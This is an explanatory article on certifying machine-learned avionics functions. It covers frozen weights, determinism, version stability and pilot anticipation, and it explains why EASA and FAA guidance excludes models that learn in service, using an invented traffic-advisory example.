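# Frozen Weights, Determinism and Version Stability in Learned Avionics

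## What frozen, deterministic and predictable mean for a learned cockpit function

Learned avionics are aircraft systems in which at least one function gets its behaviour from data. Engineers fit a mathematical model to examples and install it, rather than writing the rules themselves as they would in older avionics. The fitting produces the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the function responds to sensor data. Aviation authorities have so far written their guidance for models with frozen weights, meaning weights that stay fixed after approval, and have left models that keep learning in service to later research.

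Fixed weights let an authority test one specific version of a function and let the manufacturer install that version. The benefit to pilots is less obvious, because they need to know what their equipment is about to do, and a function that hasn't changed in ten years can still surprise them.

### Approval, type design and assurance levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each approve an avionics design and then hold every manufactured example to it. US regulations call the approved definition the type design. Under Part 21, published online in the eCFR, it consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, information on dimensions, materials and processes, the airworthiness limitations, and any other data needed to judge later products of the same type by comparison. Before issuing a type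 certificate, the FAA must find that the design and the product meet the requirements and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The applicant must check that the product conforms to the type design, and may not normally change the product between showing that it conforms and presenting it for test.

The definition of type design dates from 1964 and was not written with neural networks in mind, but a frozen model fits it well. The weights can be part of the type design, much as a drawing is. A model that changed its own weights in flight would come to differ from the design the FAA had examined.

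The authority requires more evidence for functions whose failure could do more harm. Engineers assign each function an assurance level from A to E, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches these levels to five classes of hazard: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and no safety effect (E). The level describes how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the function. It does not measure how well the function performs, and a pilot cannot use it to predict what the function will do next. The required level also depends on the kind of aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control.

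European rules for learned functions are still unfinished. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains by September 2026.

### Training, inference and the frozen model

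A model is a function f(x; w). The input x is what the sensors deliver at the moment, and w stands for the weights, of which there may be thousands or billions. Training chooses w. In the commonest method, supervised learning, engineers assemble N examples, each of them an input xᵢ with the correct answer yᵢ, and a cost function L measures how far the model's answer falls from the correct one. The training program then adjusts w, over and over, to make the average cost small:

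(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Inference is the use of a trained model to compute an output from an input. In a frozen model, inference does not change the weights w. With in-service learning, each flight can change them, so the output at time t is f(xₜ; wₜ) and depends on every change made to w up to then.

In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the autonomous-flight company Xwing list what determines a neural network's output when training and inference are both deterministic: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network in flight, and the current input. Only the input changes at run time, so they could treat the trained model as a fixed mapping and analyse it before flight.

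An invented traffic advisory serves as an example of such a function. It takes three numbers about the nearest other aircraft (its horizontal distance, its bearing from the nose and its closing speed) and returns "no action", "turn left" or "turn right". A small network computes a score for each output, and the display shows the one with the highest score. Suppose the traffic is 2 nautical miles away, 10 degrees to the right, and closing at 300 knots, which leaves 24 seconds before it arrives. The scores are 0.3 for "no action", 2.1 for "turn left" and 1.4 for "turn right", so the pilot sees "turn left".

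No aircraft carries this function, but similar systems exist. The FAA reports that in ACAS X, the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance, weighted risk models developed through machine learning replaced logic that engineers had designed scenario by scenario. Researchers have also built neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a member of the ACAS X family, and Gariel and colleagues cite attempts to prove properties of those networks mathematically.

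### Five properties that people confuse

**Frozen weights** means only that w stays the same between one approval and the next. Suppose the training examples for the traffic advisory contained airliners and light aircraft, and some years later fast delivery drones begin to fly near the airport. The weights are the same, but nobody has checked the function's answers for inputs like these, and the display may stay at "no action" while a drone crosses close ahead. The FAA expects developers to consider the operating conditions of the whole product lifetime at the start, and to deal with later departures from them through the safety monitoring that applies to every aircraft in service.

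**Determinism.** EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02) calls a system deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. For a cockpit function, any internal state must also be the same, and the output must arrive within a known time. A frozen model on suitable hardware can meet this definition, as the trade publication The Air Current points out in its glossary, although people sometimes use "deterministic" to mean conventional software as opposed to machine learning.

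A model can have frozen weights without being deterministic, or be deterministic while its weights change. A processor that adds numbers in a varying order can produce slightly different rounding errors from the same weights, which may be enough to change the answer when two scores nearly tie. A model that learns in service can still follow a deterministic learning rule, so an engineer who replays the same flights from the same starting weights will get the same final weights. This helps an accident investigator reconstruct what the model did, but it does little to help a pilot who was not on those flights predict what the model will do.

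A fully deterministic function can also surprise a pilot. For example, the cockpit display may show two encounters as 2.0 miles, 10 degrees right, 300 knots, while the function uses more precise distances, 1.96 miles in one case and 2.04 in the other. If the border between "turn left" and "no action" lies between those distances, the function will give different answers in what looks to the pilot like the same situation. This doesn't violate determinism, because the inputs differed.

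**Robustness.** Small changes in the input should not cause large or unwanted changes in the output. The vocabulary is untidy here. EASA uses "robustness" more broadly, for keeping up performance under all foreseeable conditions, and puts the narrower idea under "stability of the model", with a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

In words, two inputs within a distance δ of each other must produce outputs within ε of each other. Neural networks do not have this property automatically. Gariel and colleagues warn that the nonlinearity that makes them flexible also lets their output change suddenly between nearly identical images.

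For the traffic advisory, the formula has to apply to the scores, because the advisory itself can only switch from one answer to another. If no score moves by more than ε, the displayed answer will not change as long as the best score leads the next best by more than 2ε. With ε at 0.3, the lead of 0.7 in the encounter above is sufficient, but a lead of 0.02 would not be. The lead must fall to zero somewhere, since a function with three answers and continuous inputs has borders between those answers. Robustness can keep the borders smooth and few, but it cannot remove them.

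A function can be stable under small changes in its input and still not behave as a pilot expects. Pilots learn to turn right when they meet another aircraft head-on. A traffic advisory function could advise "turn left" in every head-on encounter, at every distance and speed, and pass any test of small perturbations. It would surprise pilots until they learned that it always advises left.

**Version stability** is the degree to which a new version of a model behaves as the old one did in the same situations. Unlike the previous properties, which concern one set of weights, it compares two. A manufacturer may record data in service, train the model further and install the result. The model is frozen between updates, but each update makes it a different function. The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version.

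Version stability is an average, so a high value can hide changes concentrated in a few situations. Suppose the new traffic advisory agrees with the old one in 99.9% of recorded encounters, and the disagreements all involve aircraft converging from the left on the approach to a single airport. A pilot based there could encounter the changed advisory every week, while a pilot based elsewhere may never notice the update.

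EASA defines a related property, the stability of the learning algorithm, which means that small changes in the training data cause only small changes in the trained model. Such stability helps an engineer who wants a new version to resemble the old one, but it describes the training method, while the pilot is concerned with the two finished versions.

EASA defines **explainability** as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes the needs of developers, certifiers and investigators, who want to understand the inner workings in depth, from those of pilots and other end users, which it covers under the term operational explainability. For example, the traffic advisory might print "traffic right, closing 300 knots" beneath "turn left" so that the pilot understands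 the advice. But if the explanation appears together with the advice, it can't help anyone foresee that advice, and it may be of little use in predicting the advice in the next encounter.

### Anticipation and its two sources

Anticipation is a pilot's ability to say in advance what the function will do in the present situation. Existing law requires something close to this for large aeroplanes. The eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires that the operationally relevant behaviour of flight-deck equipment be "predictable and unambiguous", and the European text printed with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* has the same wording. The US rule also specifies that the crew members whose performance counts are those who are qualified and trained to use the equipment.

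How predictable a learned function is depends on who is predicting it. EASA's glossary defines predictability as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state in numbers, and names missing information and excessive complexity as possible limits. An engineer with the frozen weights and the exact input can forecast the traffic advisory perfectly by running the function, but the pilot has neither. "Predictable" can also refer to statistical behaviour rather than individual outputs. Gariel and colleagues argue that training a model first and then freezing it gives confidence that it will perform predictably in flight, "at least, in a statistical sense". A statistical forecast might be that the function will give a wrong answer in fewer than one encounter in ten thousand. An authority can learn a good deal about risk from that forecast, but a pilot cannot use it to tell whether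 the next answer will be left or right.

A pilot who knows how a function works can anticipate what it will do. If engineers had written the traffic advisory as a rule, such as "inside three miles and closing, turn away from the traffic", a pilot could apply it to encounters that no one had ever flown. The FAA describes networks with thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that nobody can trace back to higher-level requirements, so even the designer of a trained network may have no short rule to give pilots. Less detailed knowledge can still help a pilot anticipate some outputs. For example, the traffic advisory ignores altitude, and a pilot who has been told this can foresee a needless "turn left" for an airliner passing a mile overhead, even without having seen that happen.

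The other source is experience of what the function does. A pilot watches it through many encounters and forms expectations, usually without putting them into words. Frozen weights seem to help most here. If the model is also deterministic, every encounter the pilot has seen remains good evidence about the function now in the aircraft. With in-service learning, the early encounters show how the function behaved with weights that have since changed.

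Such evidence covers only some of the situations a function can meet. Dividing the traffic advisory's inputs coarsely, into ten steps of distance, 36 of bearing and twelve of closing speed, gives 4,320 kinds of encounter. A pilot who met 50 a year, never the same kind twice, would need 86 years to see them all. Real functions have even larger input spaces, and Gariel and colleagues say that a neural network's is too large even for its evaluators to test completely. People generalise from the cases they have seen, assuming that similar situations get similar answers, which is safe only where the function is robust. Someone who has seen "turn left" for traffic on the right will also expect "turn right" for traffic on the left, but a network need not have that symmetry unless its engineers built or trained it in.

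The central question is whether a pilot can learn to anticipate a function with unchanging behaviour through experience alone, without any account of how it works. EASA's concept paper does not settle this. The agency includes "anticipating AI behaviour" among the things that explanations should help end users do. In a separate list of influences on trust, it includes prior exposure to the system and the predictability of its decisions as factors distinct from explainability. But trust is different from anticipation, since a pilot can trust a function without being able to predict its next output.

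A pilot can learn to predict a fixed function from experience only if a limited number of encounters, in training and in line flying, is enough to reveal its pattern, including how it behaves in the rare cases where a wrong expectation does the most harm. The function must also stay fixed. Once the manufacturer installs a retrained version, the pilot's experience is of the old one, and the expectations formed from it are reliable only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

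## Regulatory texts: why guidance stops at models that do not learn in service

Pilots can learn from experience how a function behaves only while it stays the same, and current guidance does keep it the same between approvals. EASA's concept paper and the FAA's roadmap, both from 2024, leave out in-service learning, but it is less clear that the authorities did so with pilots in mind. Most of the published reasoning comes from the FAA. Neither document is law, but manufacturers read them to find out which projects an authority is ready to discuss and what evidence it will want.

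### EASA's concept papers

EASA published Issue 01 of its concept paper in December 2021 and Issue 02 in March 2024. Issue 01 covered only what EASA calls Level 1 systems, which assist a person who still makes every decision and carries out every action. Issue 02 added Level 2 systems, which can choose and carry out actions while a user oversees them and can override them. EASA describes the contents as a first set of usable objectives and cautions that they are not yet definitive guidance. It can still apply them to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that addresses questions specific to one approval.

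Issue 02 does not cover Level 3, where the system has full authority to decide and act. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a training program looks for structure in data without correct answers attached, but not reinforcement learning. EASA also limits the guidance to models that are "frozen" when the authority approves them, which excludes online learning. It gives no reason for this last limit. EASA says the guidance does not "yet" cover Level 3 and promises to address reinforcement learning in a later update, but its statement on online learning includes neither a "yet" nor a promise. This difference may be an accident of drafting.

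EASA does give reasons for a separate limit, which is based on how much harm a failure could do. At first it will accept supervised learning only where no item containing a model needs assurance level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. Operational experience is still limited, and nobody has yet worked out an acceptable way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at those levels. The highest level allowed for unsupervised learning is D, because the methods are even less mature. Engineers also may not lower the assurance level of an item containing a model, though they sometimes do so for ordinary equipment when another part of the system guards against its failure. EASA says it will revisit these restrictions as experience grows.

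The limits on criticality and learning apply independently. Issue 02 excludes a traffic advisory system whose failure could be hazardous, even if its weights are frozen, and also excludes a harmless one that keeps learning in service.

### The FAA's learned and learning AI

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap sets out principles and a plan of work. It distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in the operating environment, from "learning AI", which keeps changing there. In a footnote, the FAA explains that it chose these terms over "off-line" and "on-line" because readers might take "on-line" to mean connected to the Internet. It adds that the distinction that matters for safety is whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in operation.

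For learned AI, the manufacturer can do the safety work during design and validation, and the authority can then accept the result. The FAA expects its existing systems and equipment regulations to be adequate, since they require equipment of any technology to perform its intended function and the risk from failures to be acceptable. Learning AI may need new regulations, which the agency suggests could involve active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

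The FAA also gives lower priority to AI that learns in service. In 2024 it thought that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, and that systems still learning in service would probably stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. On that estimate, the agency would not expect to move beyond basic research on systems that learn in service before the second half of 2027.

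Neither authority forbids a manufacturer from seeking approval for a system that learns in service. But the applicant would have to propose its own method of showing that the system is safe and persuade the authority to accept it.

### Whether the limit survives in newer texts

EASA took the first step from guidance towards regulation on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as aviation's response to the requirements of the EU AI Act. EASA's web page for the proposal does not list the excluded techniques, so the best lead is a secondary source, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, written for drone pilots. According to this summary, the article on scope, DS.AI.010, excludes online learning systems, systems whose failure could be catastrophic, hybrid AI with a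 high impact on safety, and AI verification tools whose results no human checks independently. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, as Issue 02 did.

If 120magl reports the article correctly, the frozen-model limit has moved from guidance into proposed regulation. The limit on criticality seems to have loosened. Issue 02 excluded items at levels A and B, while the summary of the NPA mentions only catastrophic failures, which correspond to level A. EASA would then be more willing to accept models in more critical functions, but only if they stay frozen in service.

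The limit could extend to many European aviation rules. Aviación al Día reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would bring the general framework into the regulations of each aviation domain. EASA's terms of reference for this work list the rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management and aerodromes, and all the related certification specifications.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper is less clear on this point. EASA published it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In the announcement, EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 automation and symbolic AI, meaning systems that reason from an explicit store of logic and knowledge. It also calls this the last concept paper foreseen under EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The new issue therefore covers two of the topics that Issue 02 left out, but the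 announcement does not mention online learning.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a private essay on the opening chapters, does not mention in-service learning either, though it describes other relaxations. The required assurance level could be lowered by one step if the applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. Large language models come into scope under strict limits on criticality. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed reinforcement learning, large language models and logic-based AI as emerging technologies for discussion, but not in-service learning. The limit most likely stands, since EASA would probably have announced so large a change, but the lack of any mention in an announcement and a summary does not establish this.

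The industry standard that both authorities are waiting for has been slow to appear. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart, is writing it under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EASA mentioned that the work was under way in 2021, and in 2024 the FAA listed its date as "TBD". *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites an open consultation on the process standard in 2025. As of June 2026, the standard was expected that December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The FAA lists the document as a standard for "learned AI safety assurance" and expects that different types of learning may need further standards, which suggests that the first edition will be for frozen models.

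### Reinforcement learning before approval

Issue 03 introduces reinforcement learning, which is a way of choosing a model's weights. Engineers can finish choosing those weights before anyone applies for approval, so introducing the method need not be a step towards models that learn in flight, although 120magl gives that impression by listing "reinforcement learning for adaptive flight control" among the challenges still to come.

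In EASA's description, an agent practises in an environment and receives positive or negative rewards for the effects of its actions, and the training program updates the model from this trial and error. In the usual notation, training looks for weights w that make the expected total reward large:

J(w) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. To train the invented traffic advisory, engineers might build a simulator and give the model 1 point for every encounter that ends with safe separation, subtracting 1 for every needless turn and 1,000 for a collision. After millions of simulated encounters, they would stop training, copy the weights into the avionics and switch the reward off. In flight the advisory computes f(x; w) with a fixed w, just as it would if trained on labelled examples.

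How a model learns is therefore a separate choice from when it learns. A supervised model could keep learning in service if something on board supplied correct answers, and a reinforcement-learning model can be frozen. The FAA's definitions fit this distinction well because they depend only on whether the algorithm changes in operation, so a reinforcement-learning model trained offline would seem to count as learned AI.

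EASA still had grounds for caution about reinforcement learning, though it did not explain them in Issue 02. Its assurance method relies heavily on data sets that are correct, complete and representative. With reinforcement learning there may be no such data set to inspect, and the evidence depends on the simulator and the rewards. If simulated aircraft always turn promptly and real ones do not, the model's fixed weights will suit the simulator rather than real traffic.

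### The reasons for leaving in-service learning out

Test evidence applies only to the version that engineers tested. The FAA gives this reason: with learning AI "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the safety case would have to cover the learning itself.

Some arithmetic shows how much the evidence loses when the weights change. Suppose engineers try the traffic advisory on 100,000 encounters, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in service, and find no wrong answers. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/100,000, so they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.003%. Now the model learns from a month of flying, and its answers change in 0.1% of encounters, a share that engineers call churn. Any encounter that the new version gets wrong is either one that the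 old version also got wrong or one where the two disagree. This gives

error rate of new version ≤ error rate of old version + churn

and the guarantee weakens from 0.003% to 0.103%, or about 34 times. The new version may well be better than the old one. The old tests can't show it, and without further tests nobody would even know that the churn was 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that engineers retrain on the ground, but there they can run new tests before a pilot uses the new version. The argument therefore supports a rule that a changed model must be tested before it is used, and a system could in principle meet that rule by testing itself on board. The FAA allows for something of the kind when it writes that a learning system must "include safety assurance as part of the process of learning", or else build that assurance into its operating environment. It considers this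 difficult and still a matter for research.

In-service learning could also make aircraft in the same fleet differ from each other. Neither authority gives this as a reason when explaining the scope of its guidance, but it follows from the long-standing rule that every delivered aircraft must conform to the type design. If each of a hundred aircraft learned from its own flights, an airline would soon have a hundred versions of the traffic advisory function, and a pilot's experience with one would not fully carry over to another. The manufacturer would also lose the ability to pool evidence across the fleet. A hundred identical aircraft flying 1,000 hours each provide 100,000 hours of evidence about one function. Once the aircraft diverge, each version has only 1,000 hours of evidence, and a fault found in one may or may not exist in the others.

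A manufacturer could prevent this divergence by pooling the data from all the aircraft and sending them all the same new weights. If it also tested the weights before sending them, it would be retraining on the ground, which the FAA already allows. The objection is strongest when each aircraft learns separately, which is what an engineer would want in order to fit the model to one aircraft's worn sensor.

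Another reason the FAA gives is that learning can make a system worse than the one the authority approved. The system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance and weakens its "original safety profile", and it may learn things that are anomalous, inaccurate or true only in a narrow setting.

The traffic advisory shows how this could happen. In flight, the model would not have the correct answers that engineers supply in the laboratory, so it would need a substitute, such as what the pilot did next. Suppose pilots at an airport with parallel runways regularly ignore "turn left" because they can see that the other aircraft is lining up for its own runway. Even if all its inputs were ordinary, the model would gradually learn to show "no action" for traffic at that distance and bearing, and would then show it in places where the other aircraft has no runway of its own to turn towards.

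A frozen model can also become unsafe, for example when delivery drones arrive at an airport. But the problem then starts outside the model, with inputs unlike those its designers planned for, and a monitor can check for such inputs. EASA asks manufacturers to define an operational design domain, a detailed description of the conditions the model is for, and to use it as a framework for monitoring data in operation. That monitor would have detected nothing wrong at the airport with parallel runways, so if a model learns in service, the model itself has to be monitored as well as the traffic.

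One possible answer is to let the model change but restrict what it can do. The FAA plans research on "runtime assurance", in which a monitor checks the output against a preset limit and a secondary system serves as the backup. The research is aimed at learned AI, though the idea would also apply to learning AI. For the traffic advisory, a simple rule might forbid "no action" when closing traffic is within three miles. The rule would catch a model that had learned to output "no action" in that situation, but not one that had learned to advise a turn in the wrong direction. The FAA also asks why a secondary system that can guarantee safe performance should be the backup and not the primary system.

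Responsibility is a further difficulty. The FAA writes that aviation regulation relies on the designer assuming responsibility for the design, and that an AI developer must be able to give assurance that the system's performance is acceptable. It does not explicitly say that learning AI is out of scope for this reason. The link comes from its footnote on terms, which distinguishes learned AI by the designer's direct control. If the system stopped issuing the advisory at the parallel runways because of how one airline's pilots behaved, the manufacturer could reasonably say that it had never designed, seen or tested the system's new behaviour.

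The manufacturer of a system that learns in service could still be responsible for the learning rule and for the limits on how far the rule could move the weights. Aircraft makers already take responsibility for parts that wear by stating how much wear is safe and when to inspect. Nobody has an equally good account of how a network's weights may safely drift, but a better engineering method could close that gap. The law could also divide the responsibility differently. The FAA says that the designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law has allocated responsibility elsewhere.

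The last reason is accident investigation. An investigator will want to rerun the function on the same inputs to see whether it produces the same answer, which requires the weights that were on board at the time. If the model is frozen, the manufacturer's copy is enough. EASA includes data recording in its framework, partly to support the investigation of incidents and accidents, but does not connect this with freezing the model. That connection is an inference, and a rather weak reason for excluding models that learn in service. A network with ten million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes, so an aircraft could save a complete copy after every flight. A model that learned during the flight would need more frequent copies, or a recording of everything that went into the learning, which an investigator could replay if the process was deterministic.

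### Whether pilots' expectations were a reason

Neither the FAA's roadmap nor the part of Issue 02 that sets its scope gives pilots' ability to anticipate a function's behaviour as a reason for leaving out in-service learning. EASA wants pilots to be able to anticipate AI behaviour, but lists this as a purpose of explainability, not as a benefit of freezing the model.

The FAA comes closer, writing that the distinction between learned and learning AI matters for safety assurance and for "educating users on the expected modes, operation, and malfunction of the automation". Elsewhere it draws on experience with complex automation to argue that pilots need a solid understanding of all three. Instructors can teach the modes of a frozen function from a manual that stays correct until the next update, whereas a learning function could change between training courses and no longer match its manual.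 But the FAA presents user education as a reason to distinguish the two kinds of AI, and does not say that learning AI must wait because pilots could not foresee what it would do.

So the steadiness that helps pilots appears to be a by-product of rules made for testing and accountability. A model retrained for an update can have its own tests and a designer who answers for it, and so satisfy every reason the FAA states for preferring learned AI, yet still behave differently from the version pilots know.

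### The case for letting a model adapt

The objection to excluding models that learn in service is that aircraft and their surroundings change, and a frozen model does not change with them. If wear made the traffic advisory's range sensor read 5% too far, an aircraft at 1.9 nautical miles would appear at about 2.0. At a closing speed of 300 knots, that error would delay any warning based on distance by about 1.2 seconds on every flight. A model that kept learning might correct for the error without anyone noticing it. Surroundings change too, as with the delivery drones. An aircraft that loses part of its tail also no longer responds as it did when engineers gathered the training data.

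These changes happen at very different speeds, and the replies work better for some than for others. Sensor wear and new kinds of traffic usually develop over months or years, which leaves time to retrain on the ground. A designer who plans for the whole product life, as the FAA expects, could include readings from worn sensors in the training data from the start. If monitoring in service shows that the plan was inadequate, the manufacturer can retrain the model, assure the new version and then install it across the fleet. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage falling performance, unexpected behaviour and data drift (a gradual change in the inputs) once a system is in use. Recalibrating or replacing a worn sensor may also be simpler than retraining the model.

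Retraining on the ground is slow, though. The FAA calls frequent offline updates both an opportunity and a challenge, because in-service data can expose a deficiency quickly, but the manufacturer must assure each revision before issuing it. Until the new version is ready, every aircraft in the fleet has the same fault. The FAA wants assurance methods that take effort "sufficient and proportional" to the revision, but had not settled on any in 2024. For AI that learns in service, it suggests recurrent certification. If an authority certified the system once a year, the model would either change without approval between certifications or stay frozen until the next one, which would again mean retraining on the ground.

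Learning is easier to accept in maintenance than on the flight deck, because a mechanic can inspect the part before anyone relies on the result in flight. The FAA describes existing AI maintenance systems that compare a real component with a digital model of it and prompt preventive work when the two diverge. It adds that an AI application could compare the two more thoroughly, particularly if it is "allowed to learn over time".

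A model with frozen weights can still adapt to some extent if it has a memory. The traffic advisory could compare its range sensor's readings with the positions that other aircraft broadcast, estimate the sensor's error and subtract it. Its output would be f(xₜ, sₜ; w), where sₜ is the current estimate and w stays fixed. Engineers can test this in advance across all plausible errors. Resetting the estimate to zero before each flight means that all the aircraft in a fleet start alike, but if each aircraft stores its estimate, they start to differ, and a pilot moving between them may notice. EASA's limit concerns learning processes and the FAA's concerns whether the system is static in operation, so the two authorities might classify a stored correction differently.

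Damage in flight is the hardest case for the exclusion. The pilot may have only seconds to respond, so a model retrained months later is no use. A memory helps only with kinds of damage that the designers foresaw and included in training. Engineers have built flight controllers that adapt in the air to handle such emergencies, and neither monitoring in service nor retraining on the ground can replace them.

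## Standards and laboratory tests: determinism under DO-178C and in a frozen network

A manufacturer that freezes a model still has to show that the software running it is acceptable, usually under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software since 2011. The standard more or less requires determinism, though indirectly. A frozen neural network can largely provide it, despite frequent claims to the contrary, if engineers control how the aircraft's processor does the arithmetic.

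### What DO-178C requires and what people read into it

DO-178C sets objectives, and more of them apply as the assurance level rises. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) assessed a neural network that engineers train during development and then freeze against these objectives. They concluded that such a network could meet every objective at level D, the level for minor failures. They also found serious conflicts between the standard and machine learning, but none concerned repeatable output.

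DO-178C expects engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. A neural network conflicts with this expectation because a training program sets its weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Another conflict concerns coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. In ordinary software, code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so one arbitrary input can run all of it, and engineers learn almost nothing from a score of 100%. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the traceability problem by treating the trained model as a set of low-level requirements, to which no objectives apply at level D. Their result therefore does not extend to more critical functions.

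The word "deterministic" is used more clearly in the rules for development tools. DO-178B, which DO-178C replaced, allowed manufacturers to qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Tool qualification now has its own document, DO-330. A rule about deterministic tools covers software such as compilers, but it does not apply directly to a network on board an aircraft, because the network is not a development tool.

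DO-330 still matters for a frozen network because a new compiler can change the network's output even when the weights stay the same. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, DO-330 lets a manufacturer reuse a qualified tool freely if nothing has changed. If only the tool's environment has changed, the manufacturer must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the manufacturer must requalify it, to an extent that depends on what the change affects.

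Most of what people say about determinism in DO-178C is inferred from how its objectives work, and the inference is soundest for testing. An engineer takes a requirement, runs a test case and compares the output with the expected one. A pass is evidence about later flights only if the software would give the same output again. Suppose the invented traffic advisory had a random component and gave a wrong answer to one particular encounter one time in 50. A single test of that encounter would have a 98% chance of passing, and 20 tests would have a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of all passing. Requirements would then be traced to test results that might not hold the next day.

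Configuration control, which means keeping an exact record of the code and data in each version, also relies on repeatable behaviour. The record would be of little use if two units with the same part number behaved differently. Dmitriev and colleagues see no difficulty in applying configuration control to machine learning at any assurance level, since engineers can store and identify a file of weights like any other file.

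Dmitriev and colleagues do object to treating that file as a "parameter data item", DO-178C's term for a file that influences how the software behaves without changing the executable code, such as a configuration table. The manufacturer must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, and they consider this impossible for a large network. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, engineers from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA treat the weights this way anyway. They see an advantage in being able to retrain the model without changing the records for the software code. As a safeguard, they limit the overall size of the weights and check that the arithmetic cannot overflow for any weights within the limit.

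That safeguard protects the arithmetic but hardly limits how a retrained model may behave. New weights could pass the check and still produce a different estimate for the same takeoff. The arrangement is more attractive to software departments than to pilots, because updates will become cheaper and perhaps more frequent if other manufacturers adopt the method.

### Time limits and the multicore precedent

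The pilot needs the right answer in time, so engineers establish a worst-case execution time, which is the longest a computation can take on the aircraft's processor. Run times can vary as long as none exceeds this limit.

Ordinary neural networks are well suited to this. The helicopter weight estimator must finish in less than a millisecond. Its code consists of fixed-length loops, so it carries out nearly the same operations whatever the input. The engineers measured its speed on two avionics processors but left the worst-case calculation, which has to allow for delays elsewhere in the computer, to a full development programme. Some other designs are less suitable. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, gives the example of a recurrent network with a variable number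 of outputs, which may not fit a hard time limit.

Aviation has had to relax its expectations about timing once before, when manufacturers began to use multicore processors. On a single core, programs take turns, and engineers can time each one separately. Multiple cores share memory and caches, so a program on one core can delay a program on another. The same program with the same input may then take longer on one run than on the next, depending on what the other cores are running. EASA accepted some variation in timing in AMC 20-193, its "acceptable means of compliance" for multicore processors, as long as the manufacturer could bound it. Manufacturers who follow AMC 20-193 identify how the cores can interfere with each other and show that every program still finishes within its time limit.

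The same approach could in principle allow the graphics processors (GPUs) on which engineers usually train neural networks. Cima and colleagues classify GPUs as multicore platforms and expect manufacturers to address AMC 20-193. That is difficult because a GPU has thousands of small processing units, and vendors treat how these units share work as a trade secret. In an appendix, Daedalean adds that modern chips may change their voltage and clock speed with temperature, or repeat a failed operation. Two GPUs sold as the same product may differ in speed because vendors disable faulty regions of a chip and data has to travel around them.

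Daedalean uses these points to justify its preference for FPGAs, chips whose logic the customer can configure. It has a commercial interest in that choice, but the secrecy of GPU vendors is a real obstacle to proving that a computation finishes within a time limit.

### Why a frozen network is repeatable

In a feedforward network, data moves in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers to the outputs. A typical layer computes

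h = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W and b are weights, and h is the list passed on to the next layer. The last layer usually omits the "max" and produces the scores. Nothing in this calculation involves a random number, a clock or a memory of earlier inputs. If W and b stay fixed and the processor performs the same operations in the same order, the same x gives the same scores down to the last bit.

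Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) concentrate on frozen models, which they call "static", in their NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. Such a model is deterministic only if the hardware and surrounding software also behave deterministically, and they may fail to do so in several ways.

**The order of addition.** Computers usually store a network's numbers in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 10⁸ therefore has no effect, because the result rounds back to 10⁸:

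(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

The two lines contain the same numbers in a different order. Each calculation is repeatable on its own, but the result can change if the order changes between runs or between the laboratory and the aircraft. The numbers inside a real network rarely differ this much in size, so a change of order usually affects only the last digits.

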